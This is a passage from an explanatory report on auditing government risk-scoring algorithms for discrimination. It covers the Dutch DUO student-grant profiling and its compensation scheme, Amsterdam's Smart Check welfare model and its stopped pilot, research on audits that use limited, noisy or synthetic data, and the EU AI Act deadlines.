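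A random sample of about 2,500 students would usually be enough to detect a difference between, say, 3% and 6%. DUO selected more students than that for targeted checks in 2014 alone, so it could have answered the question by making one year's checks random. The 3.6% rate implies that roughly 9,000 grant holders were misusing the grant in 2014. DUO's checks found 1,240 of them, or about one in seven.

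### Whether the three variables were justified

In 2014, DUO found misuse among 38.9% of the students it selected for targeted checks, more than ten times the rate in the random sample. This higher rate reflects the staff's choices as well as the score, so it isn't evidence that each of the three variables helps predict misuse.

Algorithm Audit tested the variables on the random samples. It found no significant link between age and misuse, and a significant link for education in 2014 but not in 2017. Some distance bands were linked to misuse in both years. The samples contained so few cases of misuse that the tests could easily have missed a real link, so they are weak evidence that age or education was useless for predicting misuse. But DUO should have established that the variables predicted misuse before using them on hundreds of thousands of students.

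DUO had little evidence for its profile when it started. Officials chose the variables at workshops around 2010, relying largely on experience and common sense. They set the weights using data on 934 students but kept no record of how they had picked those students. If the 934 came from earlier targeted investigations, the profile could have reproduced the bias of those investigations. DUO reviewed the profile after the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. It checked for direct discrimination but apparently not for indirect discrimination.

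Under EU law, a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group can be lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as preventing misuse of grants. But Computable reports that the Dutch data protection authority found no substantiated, objective justification for the three criteria and concluded that DUO had discriminated directly. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering DUO* (2024) argues that the profiling discriminated by socioeconomic status as well as race. The claim about socioeconomic status can be supported without population statistics, because the formula explicitly gives vocational students higher scores than university students with the same age and distance.

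### Looking for unequal treatment without protected data

Most organisations can't ask a national statistics office to link their records. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested a bias detection tool that doesn't require protected attributes. Several of the researchers work for Algorithm Audit, which offers the tool as free software.

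The tool looks for groups of similar people with different results. The auditor first chooses a bias metric, which here was whether a student had a high-risk score. The algorithm, called hierarchical bias-aware clustering, then works as follows:

1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Choose the cluster in which the metric varies most, as measured by its standard deviation, skipping any cluster already tried.
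3. Split it in two by grouping students whose education, age and distance categories match most closely.
4. Keep the split if both new clusters are large enough and at least one has an average metric no lower than the original cluster's.
5. Repeat until no further split is possible.

The second condition in step 4 makes no difference. The original average is a weighted average of the two new ones, so the new ones can't both be lower than it. In practice, only the minimum size can block a split.

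To avoid mistaking chance patterns for bias, Holstege and colleagues built the clusters on 80% of the students and tested the differences on the other 20%. They also required stronger evidence when they tested several clusters. They left out students with an unknown score, and only afterwards used the population statistics to estimate each cluster's share of students with a non-European background:

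| Cluster, 2014 | Students | High-risk score | Non-European background (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| Mainly vocational students, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The clusters and the population statistics show a disparity in the same direction. In 2019 the tool found two clusters. In one, 17% of students were at high risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European background. In the other, the shares were 46% and 36%.

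This was an easy test, however, because the tool grouped students by the same three variables DUO had used to score them and therefore largely reproduced the formula. Anyone with the scoring table could have seen that vocational students living near their parents got high scores. The tool also didn't examine the staff's choices, where most of the disparity arose.

Even with the population estimates added, the clusters show less than half of the disparity in scores. If everyone in a cluster had the same chance of a high-risk score, the rates would be about 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for other students. The actual rates among students with a score were about 37% and 16%.

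The clusters also depend on settings such as the minimum cluster size. In an earlier run on the 2014 data, Algorithm Audit set this minimum at 25,000 students. The cluster with the most high-risk scores contained only MBO 3-4 students, although MBO 1-2 students had a higher education factor and were more likely to have a non-European background. An auditor relying on that run might have investigated the wrong group first.

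Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for human experts, which seems right. The tool can show that vocational students living near their parents get high scores, but someone still has to find out who those students are and whether the difference is justified.

### Repayments and compensation

The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, before the population statistics were available. In November 2024 it decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the risk-based checks between 2012 and June 2023, because DUO had obtained the evidence unlawfully. It reserved €61 million for this, and DUO began the first repayments in September 2025.

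In April 2026 the education minister, Rianne Letschert, accepted that the state was also liable for damages. *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), her letter to parliament, sets out the planned offers:

| Group | Approximate number | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Visited but not penalised, 2012–2023 | 12,000 | €500 |
| Visited and penalised, 2012–2023 | 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest, or an individual assessment |
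| Visited during pilot schemes, 2009–2012 | up to 4,000 | One of the offers above, if they contact DUO |

Letschert expected the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. She planned for the first offers to go out after the summer of 2026 and for the last cases to finish in 2030. DUO is running the scheme itself, although some former students doubted that it would assess their claims objectively.

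Some of the compensation will go to people who were living with their parents. The government accepts this because it considers the evidence behind all the penalties unlawful, whether or not the student had misused the grant. In *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (2026), the MP Boomsma supported compensation for people wrongly labelled as fraudsters but called part of the plan unjust.

DUO and the ministry are also designing a new way to choose whom to check. The minister and her state secretary wrote to parliament in June 2026 about a behavioural study of grant misuse and an inquiry into the ministry's use of indicators related to people's origins (Letschert and Tielen, 2026).

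## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model before and after its pilot

DUO used its risk score for more than a decade before anyone compared the results with students' origins. Amsterdam's city government checked for bias before it used its model, Smart Check, which it built to pick out welfare applications for investigation. The city tested the model on recent applications, corrected the bias it found, and then ran a live pilot on people whose benefits were at stake. Bias appeared again in the pilot, but against different groups.

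The evidence comes from the city's documents and from an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city gave the journalists the model and its documentation, but privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records. The journalists therefore wrote their own tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals.

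### How Smart Check chose applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to the investigations department. Investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the person's home unannounced. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser, says more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

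The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases. It also projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

The model is an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It has 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age. They also left out postcodes because these were a likely proxy for ethnicity. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

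The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether a case was "investigation-worthy", which is broader than fraud because an honest mistake can qualify. The city admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. As at DUO, the records covered only people whom officials had already chosen to check.

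### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse Reports calculated four fairness metrics for the first version of the model:

| Metric | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
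| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three metrics, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because its flags on them were more often wrong.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that a needless investigation does harm, so every group should carry the same burden of them. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with efficiency. The choice is defensible, but of the three metrics that showed a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants, the city's showed the smallest gap. The reason is that it depends on the base rate:

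false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The published figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applications in this test and 60% of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation. Because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged, the risk to each of them was much higher than the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged. If the city had lowered that share to 13.7%, the same as the Dutch share, non-Dutch applicants whose applications did not warrant investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts. The 47% and 60% figures depend on officials' judgements, so if officials were too quick to call non-Dutch applications suspicious, the true gap was even wider.

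### The first version and its correction

For the first realistic test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch citizens than Dutch citizens, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

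The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the opposite of the model's pattern. Overall, the first version of the model was more biased than the caseworkers.

To correct it, the data scientists reweighted the training data. The usual version of this technique gives each past case a weight:

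weight = cases expected if group and label were unrelated ÷ actual cases

Suppose the file holds 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them investigation-worthy. If nationality and label were unrelated, each group would have 50 investigation-worthy cases. Each investigation-worthy Western case therefore gets a weight of 50 ÷ 40, or 1.25, and each non-Western one gets 50 ÷ 60, or 0.83. For the remaining cases, the weights are 0.83 for Western and 1.25 for non-Western. After weighting, investigation-worthy cases make up half of each group, so training is less likely to make the model use its inputs as proxies for nationality.

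Amsterdam's weights moved in these directions. The method needs each person's nationality during training but not afterwards, so the city could keep nationality out of the inputs. The method doesn't show whether the original difference came from biased investigations or real differences in the applications, because it removes the difference in either case.

After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. The city hadn't tried to correct any other gap, and the gap for men stayed about the same. Full-time parents, whom the first version had already wrongly flagged more often than others, were now at a greater disadvantage. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew substantially.

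A more accurate model can reduce bias by several definitions at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the trade-off when it writes that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. The trade-off was harder to avoid in Amsterdam because reweighting doesn't add any information about the applicants.

The city was satisfied with the model, which was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its public entry on the model in the Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

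### The live pilot

The pilot ran in 2023, from April to August according to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025) reports from the city's evaluation that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them (26%). Applicants could opt out, but nobody did.

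When the model flagged an application, an employee went through a checklist of six questions before any home visit. The questions included whether the model's three most important data points clearly indicated a problem and what the applicant's residence status was. The employee then decided whether to send the application to an enforcement specialist.

The errors had shifted since the earlier test:

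| Comparison | First version, test | Reweighted version, test | Reweighted version, pilot | Caseworkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Non-Dutch wrongly flagged 30% more often | Roughly equal | Dutch wrongly flagged more often | Dutch wrongly flagged more often |
| Sex | Men wrongly flagged 14% more often | Men, about as before | Women wrongly flagged 22% more often | Women wrongly flagged more often |
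| Parenthood | Full-time parents wrongly flagged more often | Full-time parents, with a larger gap | Applicants with children wrongly flagged more often | Not examined |

The city's own bias analysis didn't cover parenthood, so only the journalists found that gap.

Accounts of the model's effectiveness conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased and that the model was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. Çapkurt also reports that the model selected applications more effectively than the manual process.

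Both accounts could be partly right if they count different things. Suppose caseworkers had flagged 7% of the 1,582 applications, or 111, and half of those flags were wrong. That is about 55 people. If 45% of the model's 408 flags were wrong, a smaller share, it still wrongly flagged 184 people. The model would then be more precise than the caseworkers while burdening three times as many innocent applicants. (The 7% is a share of the welfare population and may not hold for new applications.)

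The pilot couldn't settle the matter because it had no proper comparison group. The joint story says that a human reviewed the same applications, but Lighthouse Reports' technical account says the model fully replaced the old screening. If so, nobody knows whom the caseworkers would have flagged during the pilot. The city also learned little about the people the model missed, because staff investigated unflagged applications only if something else looked wrong.

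### Why the bias changed

One likely cause of the model's problems is that the people it scored in the pilot were unlike those in its training data. Positive cases made up more than half of the training data, so the scores were too high for ordinary applicants. The size of the effect can be estimated:

odds in use = odds in training × (odds of a positive case in use ÷ odds of a positive case in training)

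A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 to 1. If half of the training cases were positive but only 7% of new applications deserved investigation, the odds fall to about 0.1 to 1, so an application at the threshold had roughly a 9% chance of deserving investigation. For that chance to be 56%, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about 0.94. This calculation is valid only if the scores were accurate on the training data and if positive cases had the same mix of characteristics in the training data and the new applications, as did negative cases.

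The mismatch explains the excess flags well, and Lighthouse Reports agrees that a higher threshold could easily have reduced them. But it doesn't explain why the bias reversed, which would also have required the mix of applicants within each group to change. Such a change is plausible because the earlier test covered applications made during the pandemic and the pilot didn't. The city had the same 15 inputs for both periods, so it could have trained a second model to tell the two sets of applications apart, as recommended in the three-dataset method.

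Chance could also account for much of the reversal. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22% gap would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. The significance test in the pymetrics study would then give a z of 1.5, short of the required 1.96. The gap would be significant only if almost four in five flags were wrong. The swing from men to women is larger than either gap alone, but it is only about 1.8 standard errors if the earlier test was about the same size as the pilot. The near-doubling for non-Western nationals in the first version is harder to attribute to chance, unless that group was very small.

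Noisy training labels can't explain the reversal on their own, since both versions of the model learned from the same past investigations. But the pilot also used a different process to label the flagged applications. Experts had re-examined them in the earlier test, while the pilot relied on ordinary staff who worked from a checklist and knew that their decision would affect the applicant. If the question about residence status led staff to confirm more of the flags on foreign applicants, fewer of those flags would count as wrong, and Dutch applicants would appear worse treated without any change in the model.

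The remaining explanation is that the correction helped some groups at the expense of others. The evidence is strongest for parents, because their disadvantage grew in testing, before the applicants or reviewers changed. If most full-time parents were women, the same side effect might have raised women's scores, but it didn't produce a gap against women in the test.

So the evidence suggests that a mismatch with the training data caused the extra flags, and that the reweighting contributed to the larger gap for parents. It doesn't show what caused the reversals by sex and nationality. An auditor could learn more by running both versions of the model on the pilot's applications. But investigators had no particular reason to check people whom only the first version would have flagged, so many of the outcomes would be missing.

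The numbers are also somewhat uncertain, because the city couldn't reproduce its original division into training and test data when it reran its analysis for the journalists. Some results for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the overall pattern was the same. The journalists received totals for only one characteristic at a time, so they couldn't check combinations such as women with a foreign nationality.

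Rotterdam's earlier model shows why an auditor would want the underlying cases as well as the totals. The city used it to score welfare recipients between 2017 and 2021, and it appears to have discriminated by sex and language skill, according to *rotterdam risk score*. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested for such bias. For *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*, Lighthouse Reports sought the training data, the model file and the code. With the training data, an auditor can count how many past cases support each pattern the model learned. Suppose only 30 people in the data are under 25, and investigators found violations by 15 of them. Even if officials chose the 30 at random, the true rate for young people could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. If officials chose them because of a tip-off, the rate is almost no guide to other young people.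 A model may still apply that pattern to thousands of them, and its overall accuracy will hardly suffer because they are such a small part of the test data.

### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. Paul de Koning, who had managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. The city council backed the decision in April 2024.

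Groot Wassink's stated reason was that the city couldn't rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever do so, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable. The local audit office had made a similar point a few weeks before the decision, when it advised the city executive to discuss with the council how much certainty to aim for.

The pilot would have been more useful if the city had set a limit in advance. For example, it could have decided to stop if any large group's false positive share was more than 20% above another's, and then worked out how many applications it needed to detect such a gap. If the pilot lasted five months, another 12 months at the same rate would have brought in about 3,800 more applications. That would probably have been enough to confirm or reject a 22% gap between women and men, but not to examine small groups.

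Stopping also meant returning to the caseworkers, who were biased against women and Dutch nationals according to the city's analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told the journalists that returning to them was a decision too. Groot Wassink announced a trial in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the council. The trial adds random checks to those based on suspicion, to find out whether bias plays a role. Random checks would give the city the unbiased sample that both the model and the caseworkers' records lacked.

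### The objection to the purpose

Long before the pilot, people the model would later assess advised the city to abandon the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, first heard about Smart Check in late 2021 and gave this advice in March 2022.

Its members objected to using age as a sign of risk, to processing so much personal data, and to the lack of transparency and democratic control. They also argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. At that rate, about 47 of the 1,582 applications in the pilot would have been fraudulent. Even if the model had caught all of them, almost nine in ten of the applications it flagged would have come from people who weren't committing fraud. Some of those people would have made mistakes that the city had good reason to correct, but correcting a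 mistake doesn't necessarily require an investigation.

The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead with the plan. De Koning thought the council would never have approved it, because its members had strong feelings about the benefits system and feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had distrusted the plan from the start.

The council's advice was useful evidence for an audit beyond identifying a questionable variable. Fairness metrics compare groups, so they can't show whether the overall burden is too high. A city that wrongly investigated half of the applicants in every group would have equal false positive shares. People who have been investigated can describe how a wrong flag affects them, which the auditor needs to know before deciding how many wrong flags are acceptable. Their testimony can't measure how often the model errs,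 however, or show that caseworkers err less. Van der Vliet didn't claim that caseworkers err less, and said the council had always considered the existing process discriminatory as well.

The city's main defence relied on the same point. The city executive argued in its reply to the audit office, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), that a well-designed algorithm can be more objective than a caseworker, and that human bias is at least as hard to detect as algorithmic bias. A recent case at the UWV, the national benefits agency, supports the second claim. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an internal analysis found the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more heavily. The agency's board had the analysis for about ten months before journalists reported it.

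But the defence assumes that the city must investigate applicants at roughly the present rate and need only choose who selects them. The council and its allies questioned that assumption. They wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork and the distrust recipients feel. Amnesty International goes further and wants governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms altogether (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, June 2026). More pilot data could weaken the criticism that Smart Check is inaccurate or biased, but not an objection to profiling itself.

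Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights researcher who advised the city, also opposed the model. He warned that reweighting for one characteristic could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off in ways that would be hard to detect. He also asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. The city's tests covered only applicants, so its figures would have left out anyone who didn't apply because they feared an investigation.

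## What data auditors can obtain and what EU law requires

Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests on its applicants' records and sent back totals. Outside auditors often have to accept less, such as a small sample, a file with columns removed, or artificial records that imitate the real ones. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits in *Access Denied* to measure how much such limits distort the results.

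### Simulated audits with worse data

The researchers used two public US datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and whether they reoffended within three years. The other covers 221,702 low-income New Yorkers and whether they had public health insurance. This second prediction task comes from the collection that Ding and colleagues built to replace the Adult dataset. The researchers trained a model on 70% of each dataset and gave the simulated auditor the rest. The auditor compared selection rates by race for the parolees and error rates by race for the New Yorkers.

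Both models had fairly small racial gaps, so the researchers also made versions with a very large gap by reassigning people's race according to the model's predictions. They compared three kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor receives | Similar real audit |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | Counts of right and wrong decisions in each group | The Dutch human rights institute's study of a childcare-benefits fraud model |
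| Records with decisions | Each person's data, group and outcome, with the model's decision or a way to query the model | *Machine Bias*, on the COMPAS score |
| Records without decisions | The same records, with the type of model and its settings, so that the auditor can train a copy | La Quadrature du Net's study of a French family-benefits score, which had no labelled records and used invented cases |

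Audits on complete data gave a range that contained 95% of the estimates. The researchers then damaged the data and counted how many of the new estimates fell within that range. With records and decisions, the results were:

| Fault in the data | Parole, small gap | Parole, large gap | Insurance, small gap | Insurance, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 30% of the sample | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
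| Only 3% of the sample | 24% | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| Weakest feature missing | 93% | 12% | 61% | 51% |
| Six weakest features missing | 92% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |
| 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 95% | 86% | 61% | 49% |
| 5% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 73% | under 1% | 50% | 5% |
| Synthetic records (CopulaGAN) | 6% | under 1% | 7% | under 1% |

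An estimate outside the range can still lead to the right conclusion. If complete data put a gap at 60 to 62 points and the auditor finds 55, the auditor has still found a very large disparity. Zaccour and colleagues therefore think a data holder can safely leave out weak features. That seems too lenient for large gaps, where losing even the weakest feature moved most of the parole estimates out of range. The missing features mostly made large gaps look smaller, which favoured the system's owner.

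Missing features matter only when the auditor has to run the model on the incomplete records. An owner who wants to keep some features secret can avoid this problem by supplying the decisions the model made with all its features, because deleting other columns then doesn't change the selection rates.

In small samples, an auditor can even get the direction of a gap between groups wrong. With a true gap of seven points, over 10% of the parole estimates from samples of 1,000 people reversed it. This is surprisingly high, because the standard-error formula in the pymetrics study implies a rate of only about 1% for a random sample of that size. The researchers also retrained the model on each new division of the data and resampled the results, which adds variation that an auditor of a single fixed model wouldn't face.

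Training a copy of the model worked about as well as having the original's decisions, if the auditor had an equally large sample left for testing. But training the copy uses up most of the records. For the parole data, the auditor would have needed about 160% more records to get 90% of the estimates into the range. The auditor also needs to know which model type and settings to use.

These simulations are easier for the auditor than a real audit may be, because the auditor always knows everyone's race and true outcome and the samples are random. A real owner could choose a sample that makes the model look fair, and Zaccour and colleagues cite earlier research on this tactic. An auditor who receives a sample should at least ask for the group totals of the full file and check that the sample is consistent with them.

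### Totals with added noise

Totals gave the most reliable results, even after the researchers added noise to protect privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee, usually achieved with random noise, that a published result would be almost equally likely whether or not the data contained any one person's record. A number called ε sets its strength, and a smaller ε means more noise. In this experiment:

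typical noise in each count = √2 ÷ ε

At an ε of 0.5, the noise is about 2.8 people. This is close to the average error from rounding to the nearest ten, as Statistics Netherlands did with the student-grant totals, though rounding does not give the same formal guarantee. With the full audit samples of about 7,750 parolees and 66,500 New Yorkers, all the estimates stayed within the range. At an ε of 0.05, the noise is about 28 people, and between 63% and 99% of the estimates stayed within the range.

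With only 1,000 people and an ε of 1, the share fell to between 20% and 65%. The small sample must account for most of this, since the noise was only about 1.4 people per count. (The published shares for the small-gap versions are identical for 1,000 and 5,000 people, so one set is probably a copying error.)

Noise distorts selection rates more in small groups. If a model selects 10 of 20 people, typical noise at an ε of 0.5 could change the count to 7 or 13, and the selection rate from 50% to 35% or 65%. In a group of 2,000, the same noise would change the rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

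Totals are also limited to what someone chose to measure. Accurate counts of selected patients by race, for example, wouldn't have revealed the problem with the US health-care score. Auditors could instead send their own queries to the data holder, who runs them and returns noisy totals. Zaccour and colleagues cite a project that did this with the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and Dailymotion.

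### Synthetic records

Synthetic data are artificial records generated by a program to imitate the patterns in real ones. They appeal to data holders because an auditor can analyse them like individual records without seeing any real person's file. Zaccour and colleagues tested four generators, and all of them understated the gaps in treatment between groups. Data from one generator, PrivBayes, suggested equal treatment whether the true gap was small or large.

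The large-gap versions were an especially hard test because the researchers had tied race to the model's predictions. A generator had to reproduce the combination of features behind each prediction, and one that preserved only simple links would lose most of that combination. But the generators also did badly on the small gaps.

Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, are more optimistic. They propose that an auditor who receives real data should generate a synthetic version at once and delete the original, so that there is nothing sensitive left to steal. Their generator works in three steps:

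1. Select which counts to preserve. These are the counts for every column and for the most strongly linked pairs of columns, chosen so that the links form a tree.
2. Add random noise to the counts.
3. Generate artificial people whose counts match the noisy ones.

They compared women and men on six fairness metrics, using real and synthetic versions of three datasets. The average error was below 0.1 in every experiment, which they regard as a good approximation. But many of the true gaps were small to begin with. The last column below gives the average error of an auditor who ignored the data and reported a gap of zero every time:

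| Dataset and model | Selection gap, real data | Selection gap, synthetic data | Average error, six metrics | Average error if every answer is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 0.193 | 0.011 | 0.078 | 0.092 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 0.172 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.111 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.131 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.087 |
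| Diabetes, random forest | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

The synthetic data were only slightly better than no data. In the first experiment, a gap of 19 percentage points appeared to be about one point with the synthetic data, so an auditor would have cleared a model with a large disparity.

The tree is a likely cause. In a file with 15 columns, it preserves 14 of the 105 possible pairs. Sex and income may be connected only through a chain of other columns, and the link weakens at each step. Yuan and Wang report getting better results when they set the generator to preserve the link between the protected attribute and the outcome. But an auditor can't always know in advance which links will matter. If the auditor has deleted the real data, nobody can check whether the synthetic version lost them.

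### Many models from one dataset

Auditors can't determine how a model behaves from its training data alone, even if the data are complete and accurate. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that developers can build very different models from the same data, depending on the type of model, its settings and the training method.

Suppose the training data covers 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group is qualified. One model accepts 10 unqualified men and rejects 10 qualified women, and makes no other mistakes. Another makes 10 mistakes for each sex, accepting 5 unqualified people and rejecting 5 qualified ones. Both are right about 180 of the 200 people. But the first selects 60 men and 40 women, an impact ratio of 0.67, and the second selects 50 of each. An auditor with only the training data couldn't tell which of the two models the company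 uses.

The successful copies in the simulations don't contradict this, because there the auditor knew the type of model and its settings. Cen and Alur compare four kinds of access: to the training data, the training procedure, the structure of the untrained model, and the trained model itself. Each of the first three can expose a bad choice. Facebook's formula for ranking posts, for example, once gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional content. An auditor who saw the formula could have asked the company to justify it. But only access to the trained model shows what the system does, so Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need at least black-box access, which lets them submit cases to the model and see the results.

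Black-box access lets a company keep its code and data private, and lets an auditor try cases that haven't yet come up. But Cen and Alur go too far when they say that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. Amsterdam's reweighted model had different gaps in testing and in the pilot, although the model hadn't changed. An auditor can learn from queries how a model treats a case, but not which cases it receives or what staff do with its answers. An auditor using only queries would also have missed the health-care score's poor choice of target.

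### Looking for a fairer model with few resources

If one dataset can yield many models, a less discriminatory model may exist that works as well as the one in use. A claimant in a US disparate-impact case may have to prove that it does. The obvious way to do this is to train one, but few rejected applicants have the money, expertise or data.

Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose estimating whether a fairer model with the same accuracy exists without building it. The claimant trains as few as seven small models on a small sample of the employer's data. The training penalises each model to a different degree for unequal selection rates, so each balances accuracy and fairness differently. The claimant draws a curve through the best of them and uses a formula to predict where the curve would lie for a model as large as the employer's.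 If the employer's model has a gap of 15 points in selection rates, and the predicted curve shows a gap of 5 points at the same accuracy, the claimant has evidence that a fairer alternative was available.

The employer would still have to provide test data, a small sample of the training data, the size of its model and the amount of data it used. This is much less than disclosing the whole model, but a court would have to order the disclosure if the employer refused.

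The formula's derivation relies on strong assumptions, including that the features are unrelated to the protected attribute. In most of the systems described so far, the features included many proxies for it. Cen and colleagues expect this to make little difference to the best models, and the formula still worked in simulations that broke some of its conditions, but those simulations used artificial data. The models on the curve may also take the protected attribute as an input. Some lawyers would treat that as intentional discrimination, so the employer might not be able to use the "alternative" lawfully. It is also unclear whether a court would accept a predicted model in place of a real one.

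### EU duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires the companies that build high-risk systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers) to examine some of this data themselves. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses, and decisions about public benefits are also high-risk.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. In December 2026 the position is:

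| Provision | Who it covers | Data concerned | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10: quality of data | Providers | Training data, compared with the people and setting the system is for | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 4a, formerly 10(5): protected data for detecting bias | Providers and deployers | Protected attributes in any dataset | 27 July 2026 |
| Article 26: use of the system | Deployers | Operational data | 2 December 2027 |
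| Article 27: fundamental-rights assessment | Mainly public bodies | A description of the people affected, close to a reference population | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 72: monitoring after release | Providers | Operational data | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 in practice |

The December 2027 dates apply to the uses listed above. For AI in regulated products, such as a hospital alert that counts as a medical device, the date is 2 August 2028.

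Article 72 began to apply with most of the Act in August 2026, because it isn't in any of the three sections that the amendment postpones. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define high risk are in one of the postponed sections. A provider therefore seems to have nothing to monitor under Article 72 until those rules apply.

If a provider puts a hiring tool on the market before December 2027, the high-risk duties don't apply to it unless the provider later changes its design significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Data-protection and discrimination laws already apply to all these systems.

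### How far the duties reach

Under Article 10, training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of that use. In effect, the provider must compare the training data with a reference population. A provider of a model like Amsterdam's would have to explain why past investigations were suitable data for scoring ordinary applicants.

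Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data are meant to measure, which would cover the use of cost as a stand-in for medical need. But the Act doesn't prescribe a fairness metric or a minimum level of representativeness. A provider could argue that a hiring tool is intended for applicants, and compare the tool's data with past applicants. People whom an access barrier had kept from applying would then be missing from both the tool's data and the reference group.

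Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it and ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Six months would cover a pilot as short as Amsterdam's, but the pymetrics researchers needed four years of records to follow applicants across employers. The logs also don't have to include anyone's sex or ethnicity.

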